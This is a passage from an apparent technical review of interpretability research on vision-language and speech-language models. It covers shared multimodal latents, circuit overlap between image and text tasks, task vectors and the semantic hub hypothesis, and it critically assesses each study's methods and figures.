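Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 latents in an SAE trained on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each latent, they took the five images and the five question-and-answer texts with the highest average activation, and used a larger model, LLaVA-72B, to suggest a concept for each set. If both sets yielded a concept, they compared the two phrases using the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model. They classed the latent as multimodal if both encoders gave a cosine similarity above 0.8, and otherwise assigned it to the modality whose phrase fitted its examples better.

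This produced 2,291 textual latents, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. Multimodal latents make up 4.6% of the labeled latents, compared with at least 20% for related phrases in the ordinary SAEs of Liao and colleagues.

The cut-off of 0.8 has a large effect. Lanza and colleagues varied it for 249 latents that had two phrases:

| Minimum similarity | Multimodal latents | Share of the 249 | Share of all labelled latents |
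|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 223 | 90% | 7.7% |
| 0.80 | 132 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 23 | 9% | 0.8% |

The similarity threshold of 0.8 is a compromise between coverage and agreement, and the scores have no natural gap there. A latent with a similarity of 0.79 counts as purely textual or purely visual, even if its two phrases are nearly synonymous.

The cut-off does not explain the whole difference. Even before it was applied, only 8.6% of the labelled latents had two phrases, compared with at least 65.6% in Qwen2.5-VL with an ordinary SAE. Dictionary size and the number of active latents are unlikely to be the reason, since the first is similar in both studies and the second is the same. The models, layers and labelling methods differ. Lanza and colleagues asked for a common concept directly from each set of examples, and only 58% of the latents received any label. Liao and colleagues compared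 a direct method of this kind with their own, which describes each example first. At layer 5, the direct method labelled 66.4% of latents and theirs labelled 98.8%. A method that often fails to produce a label will result in fewer latents with labels in both modalities.

The number of multimodal latents found also depends on the texts paired with the images. Captions describe what is visible, so a latent for dogs has many chances to fire on both the picture and the caption. Questions and answers about images contain more advice and reasoning. For example, one textual latent fires on words about waiting for a turn to bat. When Lanza and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same SAE and latents with another set of questions based on the COCO photographs, the number of multimodal latents among the first 1,000 fell from 19 to 9.

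The procedure could also have inflated the 4.6% agreement rate, because the prompt for the image concept included the question and answer, and the prompt for the text concept included the picture. The instructions told LLaVA-72B to focus on the relevant modality, but the other could still have influenced the phrase it produced.

Neither count depends much on how strongly a latent fires in each modality. A latent that fires at 50 on pictures of kayaks and at most 1 on the word "kayak" could count as multimodal, because the texts that activate it most would still all be about kayaks. Only an intervention could show whether the weak response to the word has any effect. Lanza and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT with one latent of each type while it wrote a story. The multimodal latent seemed to change the story most, but one example of each type is too few to compare the types.

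### Comparing dictionaries before and after image training

Counting shared latents in a finished model doesn't show which ones came from the earlier text-only model. Model diffing addresses this by comparing dictionaries from different stages of training. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three vision-language models: LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. For each one, the paper starts with existing SAEs trained on text for the underlying language model, then continues training them on the vision-language model's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions.

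They trained three versions that differed only in which tokens counted towards the reconstruction loss: text tokens, visual tokens, or both. Then they compared each latent's new direction with its old one. The version trained on text tokens stayed closest to the original dictionary and explained the most variance. The versions that included visual tokens moved further away, mainly in early layers.

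Suppose a latent starts along the text direction for a concept, and the image direction for that concept is somewhat different, as with baseball in CLIP. Training on text would leave the latent's direction unchanged, but training on images or on a mixture would turn it towards the image direction. We would expect the observed drift if pictures and text used somewhat different directions for the same concepts.

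We would also expect this if the SAE needed latents for things that have no counterpart in text. Because the dictionary has a fixed size, training can repurpose a latent that is rarely useful for the new data to represent something found only in pictures. The latent then represents something different, but the model's original feature may still be there. Batra and colleagues attribute the early drift to a mismatch between the adapter's output and the language model's own directions. That agrees with the late convergence Venhoff and colleagues measured, although here too the visual tokens may simply resemble text from later layers.

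Because of this drift, the researchers used the version trained on text tokens for the rest of their work. A text token can attend to the picture, so its vector may contain visual information while staying close to the directions already in the text dictionary. They defined a latent as adapted to vision if its direction was among the 25% that rotated most and it responded at all when the model processed questions with images. About 5% of latents in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5 met both conditions.

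These figures do not measure how many features image training changed, because the first condition always selects a quarter of the latents, however little they have rotated. The result therefore cannot exceed 25%. Batra and colleagues mention that nearly half of the latents do not respond to the image questions. If rotation and response were unrelated, roughly half of the selected quarter, or 13% of all latents, would meet both conditions by chance. The figure for InternVL3.5 is no higher. An absolute cut-off, such as a cosine below 0.8, would allow a fairer comparison between models.

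The interventions say more about what the selected latents do. Within the adapted set, the researchers looked for latents that fired more often on questions about spatial relations, and kept those that still fired when a neutral question replaced the original. To remove such a latent's direction $v$, of length 1, they changed the vector $y$ at every text position and in every layer:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v.$$

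Removing the top latents one at a time lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on general questions about images hardly changed. In PaliGemma 2, removing random latents from the same layers lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points. The researchers tested each latent on questions drawn from the examples that activated it most, so the drops would probably be smaller on spatial questions in general.

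The choice of latents depended on the comparison with the text dictionary. When latents were selected without requiring that they be adapted, removing them also lowered general accuracy by 24 to 26 points. In an SAE trained from scratch on the same data, the top ten spatial latents fired on every test example, and removing them had almost no effect.

The comparison most relevant to reuse is between two stages of PaliGemma 2. The earlier version already had a vision encoder and an adapter but had not yet been instruction-tuned. Removing the same ten directions from it lowered spatial accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the later version. Two of the directions, for "behind" and "facing", reduced accuracy only in the later version. Batra and colleagues conclude that the model mostly acquired these spatial features during multimodal training. But the earlier version could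 already process images, so the comparison does not show what the directions did in Gemma 2, the text-only model it was built on. A small effect could also mean that the feature existed but the earlier version had not yet learned to use it for these questions. A more direct test of whether the spatial features came from text would be to remove the original, unrotated directions from Gemma 2 while it answers written questions about what is left of or behind something.

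## Whether the same task uses the same circuits in images and text

A model could represent a horse along the same direction in text and images but still use different components to count horses in each. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) identified the components that vision-language models use to answer matched questions about images and text. On average, only 18% of these components were the same for both. A 2026 study found that a text model and a related vision-language model shared 74.5% of neurons. The figures differ mostly because the studies used different criteria for which components were important.

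### Five tasks in two versions

Nikankin and colleagues studied why VLMs usually answer questions about text more accurately than the same questions about images. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B. Gemma, for example, counted objects correctly 89.3% of the time from a list of words and 73.4% of the time from a picture. Gemma's language model processed images from the start of its training, while Qwen2-VL's began as a text-only model.

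| Task | Text version | Image version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | a list of seven objects | a generated picture of the objects | How many are trees? |
| Arithmetic | a typed sum | the sum in black print on white | What is the result? |
| Spatial order | a description of four coloured objects in a row | a rendered scene with the objects | What colour is the third from the left? |
| Factual recall | the name of a person or landmark | a photograph | Which sport, instrument or country? |
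| Sentiment | a short description of a scene | a generated picture of it | Is it happy, sad or neutral? |

A component here is an attention head or an MLP neuron at one position in the prompt, so the same neuron at two positions counts twice. To score the components, the researchers paired each prompt with another that has a different answer, such as three trees and four trees. If component $u$ has activation $a_u$ on the prompt and $a'_u$ on its partner, the score is

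$$E(u) = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\partial\,\text{LD}_i}{\partial a_u}\,\right|.$$

LD is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the partner's answer. The gradient is an average over five points on a straight line between the two prompts' input embeddings. If a neuron's activation is 2 for three trees and 5 for four trees, and the average gradient is −0.1, its score is 0.3. This method, called attribution patching, resembles the gradient score for GPT-J's neurons, but it estimates the effect of replacing a neuron's activation with the partner's activation instead of with zero.

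The researchers scored components on 75% of the prompts and tested the circuits on the rest. In the test, the circuit's components process the prompt as usual, and every other component takes its activation from the partner. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives:

$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}.$$

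Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 6, and this margin falls to −4 when all its components take the partner's activations. A circuit with a margin of 4 recovers 8 of those 10 points, so its faithfulness is 80%. For each model, task and modality, the researchers kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images.

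### How much the circuits overlap

The researchers divided each circuit by position. The data positions hold the image patches or the text that replaces them, the query positions hold the question, and the answer position is the last token, from which the model produces its answer. Query and answer positions are easy to match because both versions ask the question in almost the same words. An image patch has no counterpart in a list of words, so for the data positions they compared only which heads and neurons appeared, ignoring their positions.

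The overlap score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 components that share 30 have 170 different components between them, so the score is 30/170, or about 0.176. Some of this would happen by chance. With about 1,050 components to choose from, two random sets of 100 would have an expected score of about 0.05. Nikankin and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that chance is 0 and identical circuits are 1:

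$$\text{corrected IoU} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.176 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.13.$$

They computed the scores separately for heads and neurons and averaged the two, because otherwise the far more numerous neurons would dominate.

The corrected overlap was close to zero in the data positions, 12% in the query positions and 38% in the answer position. If two circuits are equally large and chance overlap is negligible, a score of 38% means that each circuit shares about 55% of its components with the other, and a score of 12% means about 21%.

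The correction also doesn't account for differences in circuit size. If one circuit has 100 components and the other has 500, the score cannot exceed 0.2, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The image circuit contained a larger percentage of the components than the text circuit in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. For sentiment in Qwen2-VL, the image circuit contained 10% and the text circuit 2%. Much of the size difference may be at the data positions, since images have many more tokens, but any difference at other positions lowers the score there too.

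### Different components that do the same job

The two circuits can compute the same thing even if their overlap is low. Suppose ten neurons at the answer position each provide a tenth of the push towards "three", for words and pictures alike, and eight are enough for 80% faithfulness. If small differences in the scores lead the search to drop neurons 1 and 2 for text and neurons 9 and 10 for images, the circuits share six neurons out of ten, so the IoU is 0.6. With more redundancy, the overlap can be even lower.

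Nikankin and colleagues tested for this by exchanging parts of the circuits. For instance, they took the text circuit, replaced its query part with the query part of the image circuit, and measured faithfulness on the text task:

$$F(\text{data}_{\text{text}} \cup \text{query}_{\text{image}} \cup \text{answer}_{\text{text}}).$$

The researchers did the reverse for the image task and averaged the two results. On their scale, 0 is the result with a random part of the same size and 1 is the result with the original circuit. Swapping the query or answer parts had little effect. Swapping the data parts lowered faithfulness to the level of random components, even though the researchers let each swapped component work at every data position.

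They conclude that the query and answer parts are functionally equivalent, and that images and text differ mainly in how the model processes the data. However, the exchange changes only which components keep their own activations, and doesn't move any activations from an image run into a text run. A neuron chosen because it matters for images may help with text by carrying a different signal there. The result is therefore evidence that either set of components is enough for the task, but not that they use the same feature directions.

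LatentLens suggests that image patches enter the model already resembling its middle-layer representations of words. If so, patches would need less early processing than words do, which would make the failure in the data positions less surprising.

### How much overlap the same circuit would show

A score of 1 is an unrealistic standard for "the same circuit", because repeated searches do not find exactly the same components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches in small language models with resampled or paraphrased prompts, using scores from the same family as Nikankin's. The circuits changed considerably, even though the model and task were the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats this variation as a known weakness of such scores and proposes a more stable one.

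Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such differences can be misleading. They gave five small language models a task that only required copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 resulting circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but a core of components shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The tests can detect real differences, as they did in small transformers trained to follow two rules with separate components. The researchers did not examine components at particular positions, which are the units in Nikankin's circuits.

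The 38% overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much two text circuits found on different prompts overlap. If they overlapped by 60%, then 38% would be nearly two thirds of the highest overlap one could expect.

For comparison, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the connections in circuits for different text tasks often had an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.05 to 0.15. Connections are harder to match than components, so these values are only roughly comparable to the 12% and 38%. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) measured how well a circuit for one text task performs another. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between tasks about linguistic form and 0.14 between tasks that require knowledge or reasoning. By contrast, the query and answer exchanges succeeded, though each replaced only one part of the circuit and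 left the rest suited to the task.

### Moving visual tokens back to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual tokens become more similar to the matching text as they pass through the layers. They suspected that this happens too late, after the question's tokens have drawn the information they use from the picture. They tested this with back-patching. In Qwen2-VL's counting task, for example, they stored the visual tokens' vectors from around layer 20, ran the picture through again, and replaced their vectors around layer 15 with the stored ones. The tokens after the picture could then use more processed versions of its patches.

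Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, but Qwen2-VL gained only 0.3 on factual recall. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

These gains use the best layers for each model and task, so they are probably somewhat too high. In a model with 40 layers, the search covers up to 19 × 21 pairs of layers and three ways of patching around them, or 1,197 settings. The best of so many settings would often show a small gain even if back-patching did nothing.

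Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing, which might improve accuracy even if the tokens don't become more like text. As a control, the researchers back-patched the data tokens of the text prompts, which don't need to become more like text. The gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on text often had little room to rise. Qwen2-VL already solved 99.2% of the written sums, so no intervention could have added more than 0.8 percentage points. The control would be more convincing if it were limited to tasks where text and image accuracy start at similar levels.

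Repeating the back-patching lowered accuracy in almost every case, so extra processing alone does not keep helping. In factual recall, Qwen2-VL and Gemma gained little, and the text control did better in more than half of the settings, even though earlier access to a recognised face might be expected to help most on this task.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) found in *Process then Retrieve* that in PaliGemma too, visual tokens change little from layer to layer. When they overwrote the visual tokens in layers 15 to 17 with their vectors from layers 2 to 4, the output hardly changed. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical outputs, averaged 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to text tokens. If late visual tokens differ so little from early ones, it is also unclear why moving them back to earlier layers should help.

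However, the test makes visual tokens look more stable than they are. PaliGemma has only 18 layers, so by layer 15 few layers remain in which the text positions can use information from the image, and the last layer's output for visual tokens can't affect the answer at all. Overwriting the visual tokens in the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89. Unlike the visual condition, the text condition also overwrote the position that produces the output.

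### Why a related study found 74.5%

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which takes only text, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both are further-trained versions of the same language model, so their neurons can be matched one to one. Of the 6,312 neurons that met the study's criterion in at least one model, 4,703 met it in both. Another 667 met it only in Qwen2.5-Math, and 942 only in Qwen2.5-VL. Four other pairs of models shared 48.0% to 71.5% of such neurons.

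The study uses "neuron" for a row or column of any of several weight matrices, including those in the attention layers. A neuron counts as active if removing it changes its layer's output by more than a set threshold on every problem. Most of the shared neurons are attention keys, which help determine how much other tokens attend to a token. The text model worked through written arithmetic problems, and the vision-language model geometry problems with diagrams. The geometry inputs also contained the written problem and the model's written solution, so much of the shared activity may come from processing text.

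This criterion selects almost the opposite of what attribution patching does. For example, a key that marks the end of a sentence has the same activation for three trees and four trees, so $a'_u - a_u = 0$ and Nikankin's score for it is zero. But the other study would include this key, because removing it changes the layer's output on every problem. That study would exclude a neuron that responds only to triangles, because it does nothing on the remaining problems.

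The ablation supports this reading. When the researchers removed the shared neurons, three VLMs scored 0.0 on every benchmark, while removing the same number of random neurons did much less damage. One of the benchmarks, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of zero suggests that the models stopped producing usable answers. The shared neurons are clearly necessary, but probably more for producing language than for reasoning.

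Transferring weights provides more specific evidence. The researchers moved the shared neurons' weights in Qwen2.5-VL-7B partway towards those of Qwen2.5-Math, and one of its scores on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 37.5 to 42.1. Changes learned from text can therefore improve answers about images, which would be unlikely if these neurons had very different roles in the two models. But the gains varied widely, and LLaVA-Next-8B improved by only 0.2 points on the same measure.

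Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, searched six vision-language models for attention heads that attend from a question to the evidence that answers it in a long mixture of text and images. They took the top 5% of heads for each kind of evidence. On average, 51% of the top heads for text were also top heads for images. When they rendered the text as an image, the overlap with ordinary text was 79%. Which heads a model uses therefore seems to depend more on the content of the evidence than on whether it enters as tokens or as pixels.

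They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with the earlier text-only Qwen3-8B. Of the 58 top text heads in the vision-language model, 46 were already top heads in the text model. Li and colleagues report overlap as a share of one set, so the table converts their figures to IoU. Only Nikankin's figures are corrected for chance.

| Comparison | Models | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues: query positions, text and images | one | 12% |
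| Nikankin and colleagues: answer position, text and images | one | 38% |
| Li and colleagues: retrieval heads, text and images | one | about 34% |
| Li and colleagues: retrieval heads, text and pictures of text | one | about 65% |
| Li and colleagues: text retrieval heads before and after image training | two | 66% |
| *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* | two | 74.5% |

The two comparisons between related models give the highest scores, which suggests that image training leaves most of the existing components in place. The scores do not establish that the models use those components the same way for images as for text.

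Retrieval heads also provide a version of the missing baseline, the overlap within a single modality. When Li and colleagues changed only the length of the input, from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, 71% of the text heads and 60% of the image heads stayed in the top group. The 51% overlap between text and images is a fairly small drop from those figures. The heads that left the top group had not lost their function. In Qwen3-VL-8B, disabling the image heads found with short inputs reduced accuracy on the longest image inputs to zero.

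### Moving a task from text to images

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, moved activations between modalities, which the exchange of circuit parts could not do. They gave a model five written examples of a task, such as animals paired with their Latin names, and stored the vector at the token just before the next answer, which they call a task vector. Then they showed the model a picture of another animal without any instructions and inserted the task vector at the same layer and the corresponding position. If the model answers with the Latin name, theLLM got the task from the vector.

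The tests used six tasks of this kind, involving countries, animals and foods. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would be right 14% of the time. Without examples, the models were right at most 1% of the time.

| Model | Written examples in the prompt | Vector from written examples | Image examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | 32% | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% |
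| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% |

A single vector thus worked better than the full written examples it came from. When the examples were in the prompt, the models often just described the picture or repeated the input. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples work less well because the model must recognise each picture before it can infer the task.

The vectors also transferred from the original language models. LLaVA reached 37% accuracy with a task vector from Vicuna, which takes only text, and 32% with its own. Idefics2 reached 52% with a vector from its original language model and 51% with its own. Vectors for the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.95 between LLaVA and its original model and 0.89 between Idefics2 and its original model, while vectors for mismatched tasks averaged 0.58. This supports the same-effect claim more directly than overlap scores do, because an activation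 learned from text alone changed how the later model responded to a picture.

However, the vector represents an instruction rather than anything in the picture, and it sits at a text position, so the experiment doesn't show that "wolf" and a photograph of a wolf have the same representation. In Idefics2, task vectors cluster by task, while the image and text tokens they summarise still cluster by modality at the same layer. This agrees with the circuit results, in which images and text differ most in the data positions and least at the end.

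### Tracing circuits through features

Attention heads and neurons can be too coarse to show where text and image processing overlap, because one component may carry different features for each. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits of features in Gemma-3-4B. They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its input.

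With the attention patterns fixed at their values for one prompt, the effect of each latent on later ones becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

If a latent for planets has strength 4 and the weight from it to a later Mars latent is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Mars latent. The researchers computed these contributions for a whole prompt, dropped the small ones, and manually grouped latents with similar roles. The graph includes the transcoders' errors as separate nodes, which show how much the latents leave unexplained.

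For a picture of Mars, the circuit leads from latents for planets in general to more specific visual ones, and then to a latent that responds to both pictures of Mars and the word. Latents that respond to both mostly appeared from about layer 20 of 34 onward. In the same model, Wybitul and colleagues could turn many animal words into recognisable pictures from layer 1. These findings are compatible because a word and a picture can have similar directions in an early layer even if no single latent fires for both, as with baseball in CLIP.

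To test the circuit, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual Mars latents in the middle layers and activated the Earth latents they had found with another picture. The later latents and the model's answer changed from Mars to Earth. This shows that the visual part of the circuit affects the answer. It doesn't show that a sentence about Earth would have the same effect, because both sets of latents came from pictures.

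*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also traces paths from image patches to caption words and finds that nouns and adjectives depend on small, relevant parts of the image.

The evidence on arithmetic is less clear. When Gemma was shown a picture of an unfinished sum, 1 + 2, visual latents for the numeral 3 activated in its intermediate layers. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that it adds partly in a visual format. But in the middle and upper layers they also found latents for mathematical operations, which they suspect do the addition in the same format as text. They say they often could not tell whether a latent helps to compute a result or only represents it.

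In another example, Gemma answered that a six-fingered hand had five fingers. The researchers found latents elsewhere that respond to groups of three objects, so the model has some means of counting objects in images. For the hand, they found no latent for six, and the circuit ran directly from the visual concept of a hand to the number five. The model seems to have answered from what it associates with hands instead of counting the fingers. This is one manually labelled circuit in one model, but it shows that a VLM can answer a counting question about a picture without using a counting circuit.

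## A common space for languages, code, images and sound

Most of the circuit studies compare text with images, but the semantic hub hypothesis covers more kinds of input. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model's early layers map every kind of input into one shared space, its middle layers compute there, and its late layers convert the result into the required output form. The name comes from a theory of how the human brain stores concepts. Their evidence is good for different forms of text but weaker for images and sound. Later work suggests that spoken words pass through text-like representations, and that tone of voice often reaches the language model but has little effect on its answers.

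### Two tests of the hypothesis

The first test is whether inputs with the same meaning are more similar than inputs with different meanings. If $x$ is a Chinese sentence, $y$ its English translation and $u$ an unrelated English sentence, then in the middle layers we should find

$$\cos(h(x), h(y)) > \cos(h(x), h(u)).$$

The second test concerns the language that dominated training. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues had given Llama-2 simple tasks in other languages, such as repeating or translating a word. Its intermediate activations were closer to English words than to words of the language it was about to produce. Wu and colleagues turned this into a general prediction for the logit lens:

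$$p_\ell(\text{English word} \mid h) > p_\ell(\text{Chinese word} \mid h).$$

For example, when the prompt is "This paper is so hard to" in Chinese, the lens should rank "write" above its Chinese equivalent in the middle layers, even though the model will continue in Chinese.

Wu and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,260 professionally translated English-Chinese sentence pairs. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mixture of languages. In all four models, the internal representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

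The second test used 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia as input to Llama-3. In the early layers, the lens decoded neither the English nor the Chinese word. It favoured the English word from about layer 17 to layer 31, and the Chinese word after that. A lens biased towards English would give the same result, but the pattern reversed in Baichuan-2, where English text produced intermediate activations closer to Chinese words.

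BLOOM passed the first test, but in its middle layers the lens showed no clear language, mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. A model can therefore represent translations similarly even when no language dominates and the lens can't decode the shared space. The popular summary that such models "think in English" is too strong, because sharing across languages seems to be more general than the English that the lens shows in some models.

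Arithmetic gave similar results. "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar vectors, as expected, because "5" and "five" already have similar embeddings. More interestingly, "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with other values, though this could partly be because expressions with equal values tend to contain numbers of similar size. In Python code, Llama-2's middle layers gave the word "and" a higher probability than the actual next token after 6,923 commas in lists.

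The strictest control used sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" and a logical notation for their meaning. Swapping the two names in the notation keeps all the words but changes who sold the cake. In 2,233 such cases, sentences were on average still closer to the correct notation than to the swapped one, so overlapping words can't explain the result. BLOOM did little better than chance on this control.

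All of these inputs are text, like the ASCII and SVG drawings, so they belong to a single modality. For images, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs and found that matching pairs were closer than mismatched ones in both LLaVA and Chameleon. They also gave LLaVA pictures of a single colour. Even at the best layers, the colour's name was the lens's top word for just over 20% of patches. For sound, they used SALMONN, a language model with an audio encoder, and 1,000 ten-second clips with labels like "duck quacking". In the middle layers, the clips were closer to their own labels than to others.

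### How little the similarity test requires

Two largely separate spaces can pass the first test. Suppose that every picture and caption vector has length 1, but its component in the dimensions that both modalities use has length only 0.1. If a picture and its caption match perfectly in those dimensions, their cosine is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The picture's cosine with an unrelated caption might be 0, so the inequality holds even though 99% of each vector's squared length lies in dimensions that the other modality doesn't use.

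Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, compared three audio-language models' MLP activations for recordings and written descriptions, such as an angry voice and "The speaker feels angry". Whether the labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in cosine similarity for emotion, the speaker's gender and the language spoken, and at most 9.7% for animal sounds. Nearly all the rest came from some labels having high similarity whatever they were paired with. The comparison used all layers at once, so a similarity confined to the middle layers of the residual stream would count for less than in Wu's test.

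The logit lens has a different bias. In LLaVA and SALMONN the output vocabulary contains only text, so the lens returns text whatever the activation represents. Wu and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing the right words with wrong ones. But the lens can't show how much of the model's representation of a picture or sound has no word near it.

### Changing the shared space

Even a strong similarity could be a by-product of training that later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues therefore changed activations using directions from English words and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The table gives their best settings.

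| Input | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | add "good" minus "bad", or the reverse | shifts sentiment about as well as words from the text's own language |
| Sums such as "4=1+" | add "two" minus "three" | model writes "2+1" instead of "3" in over 90% of 846 sums |
| "range(" in Python | add "start" minus "end" | model writes two arguments instead of one in up to 67% of 159 calls |
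| Two-colour pictures, in Chameleon | replace one colour's patches with the word for a third colour | model names the new colour and the unchanged one in over 80% of 48 cases |
| Animal sounds, in SALMONN | add another animal's name minus the right one | answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" shift in the expected direction |

In the arithmetic case, once the model has written "4=1+2", the incomplete sum is part of its input, and that is enough to explain the "+1" that follows. Wu and colleagues instead take the "+1" as a sign that the edit changed the model's reasoning.

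The last two experiments are more relevant to new modalities, and both have a sensible safeguard. Inserting "green" might make a model say "green" whatever the question, so the picture has a second colour that must stay the same. In the animal test, the inserted word is never the answer. The model has to infer "not a mammal" from "duck", so later layers must process the word's direction at the position of a sound.

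However, the inserted vectors come from words, and later layers may be able to use a word's vector wherever it occurs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the same problem for patching, where an edit can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues only tested inserting vectors. To show that the model represents a pictured colour along the word's direction, they would also have to remove that direction and check whether the model can still identify the colour.

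### Models that learn images and text together

Chameleon passed the similarity test, but its image and text representations are nearly as separate as those in the invented example. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3, which learned images and text together from scratch, with four models built on existing language models. In Chameleon, the median cosine between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10 in every layer. No cluster of vectors in Chameleon or Emu3 contained both modalities. In LLaVA, the cosine rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and clusters in the late layers contained both modalities.

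Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained jointly on text and images, share less between the two than text models that had images added later. They can still describe pictures because much of the information reaches the text through a single token, a special marker placed after each image. By the middle layers, this marker's vector summarises what the image shows. Serra and colleagues blocked the text positions from attending either to the marker or to all the image tokens before it.

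| Model and task | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Rest of image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

They also took the marker's vector from a picture of one animal and pasted it into the run for a picture of another. This made the first animal the more probable answer in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, but had no effect in LLaVA. In Wu's colour experiment, the inserted word may therefore have influenced Chameleon's answer through the marker's summary of the patches.

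Chameleon and Emu3 stand out for being trained from scratch, generating images as well as text, and using image tokens that describe local visual detail more than content. Generating images isn't enough to cause the separation, because two of the other four models also generate images and their modalities still mix. Nor does image information have to pass through the single marker. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the marker hidden, it learned to pass the information through other image tokens.

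The separation between image and text vectors also has some function. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that the direction between them has a causal effect on spatial reasoning in both sizes of Chameleon. A direction computed from images of random pixels also has this effect, so it must reflect the modality itself and not anything the images show.

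### Spoken words pass through text

Speech allows a better test of how much the starting point matters. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that read and produce speech as sound tokens. These tokens typically come from HuBERT, an audio model trained without text. The training data mixes speech and text within a sentence, so a few written words may follow a few spoken ones. The models are never trained to transcribe speech.

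In a model based on Llama-3.2-3B, the logit lens gave sound tokens most of the probability in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 2 to 25, and sound tokens again in the last layers, as the hub hypothesis predicts. For 62% of words, the word just spoken was in the lens's top ten. Sometimes the text changed as the word was spoken, with "kingdom" first appearing as "king" and "lime" as "lie". After a spoken "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens also showed "London".

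The score is generous, because a word counts if it reaches the top ten at any layer and at any point while it is being spoken. Random words of similar frequency scored much lower, though, and LatentLens and linear probes gave similar results. Sternberg and colleagues also trained versions of the model that differed in their starting weights and data:

| Starting weights | Training data | Spoken word in the top ten |
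|---|---|---|
| Text model | speech, text, and one third mixed sentences | 48.8% |
| Text model | the same, with two thirds mixed | 49.1% |
| Text model | the same, with five sixths mixed | 2.7% |
| Text model | speech and text, never mixed | 3.8% |
| Text model | speech only | 0.2% |
| Random | speech, text, and one third mixed | 2.2% |

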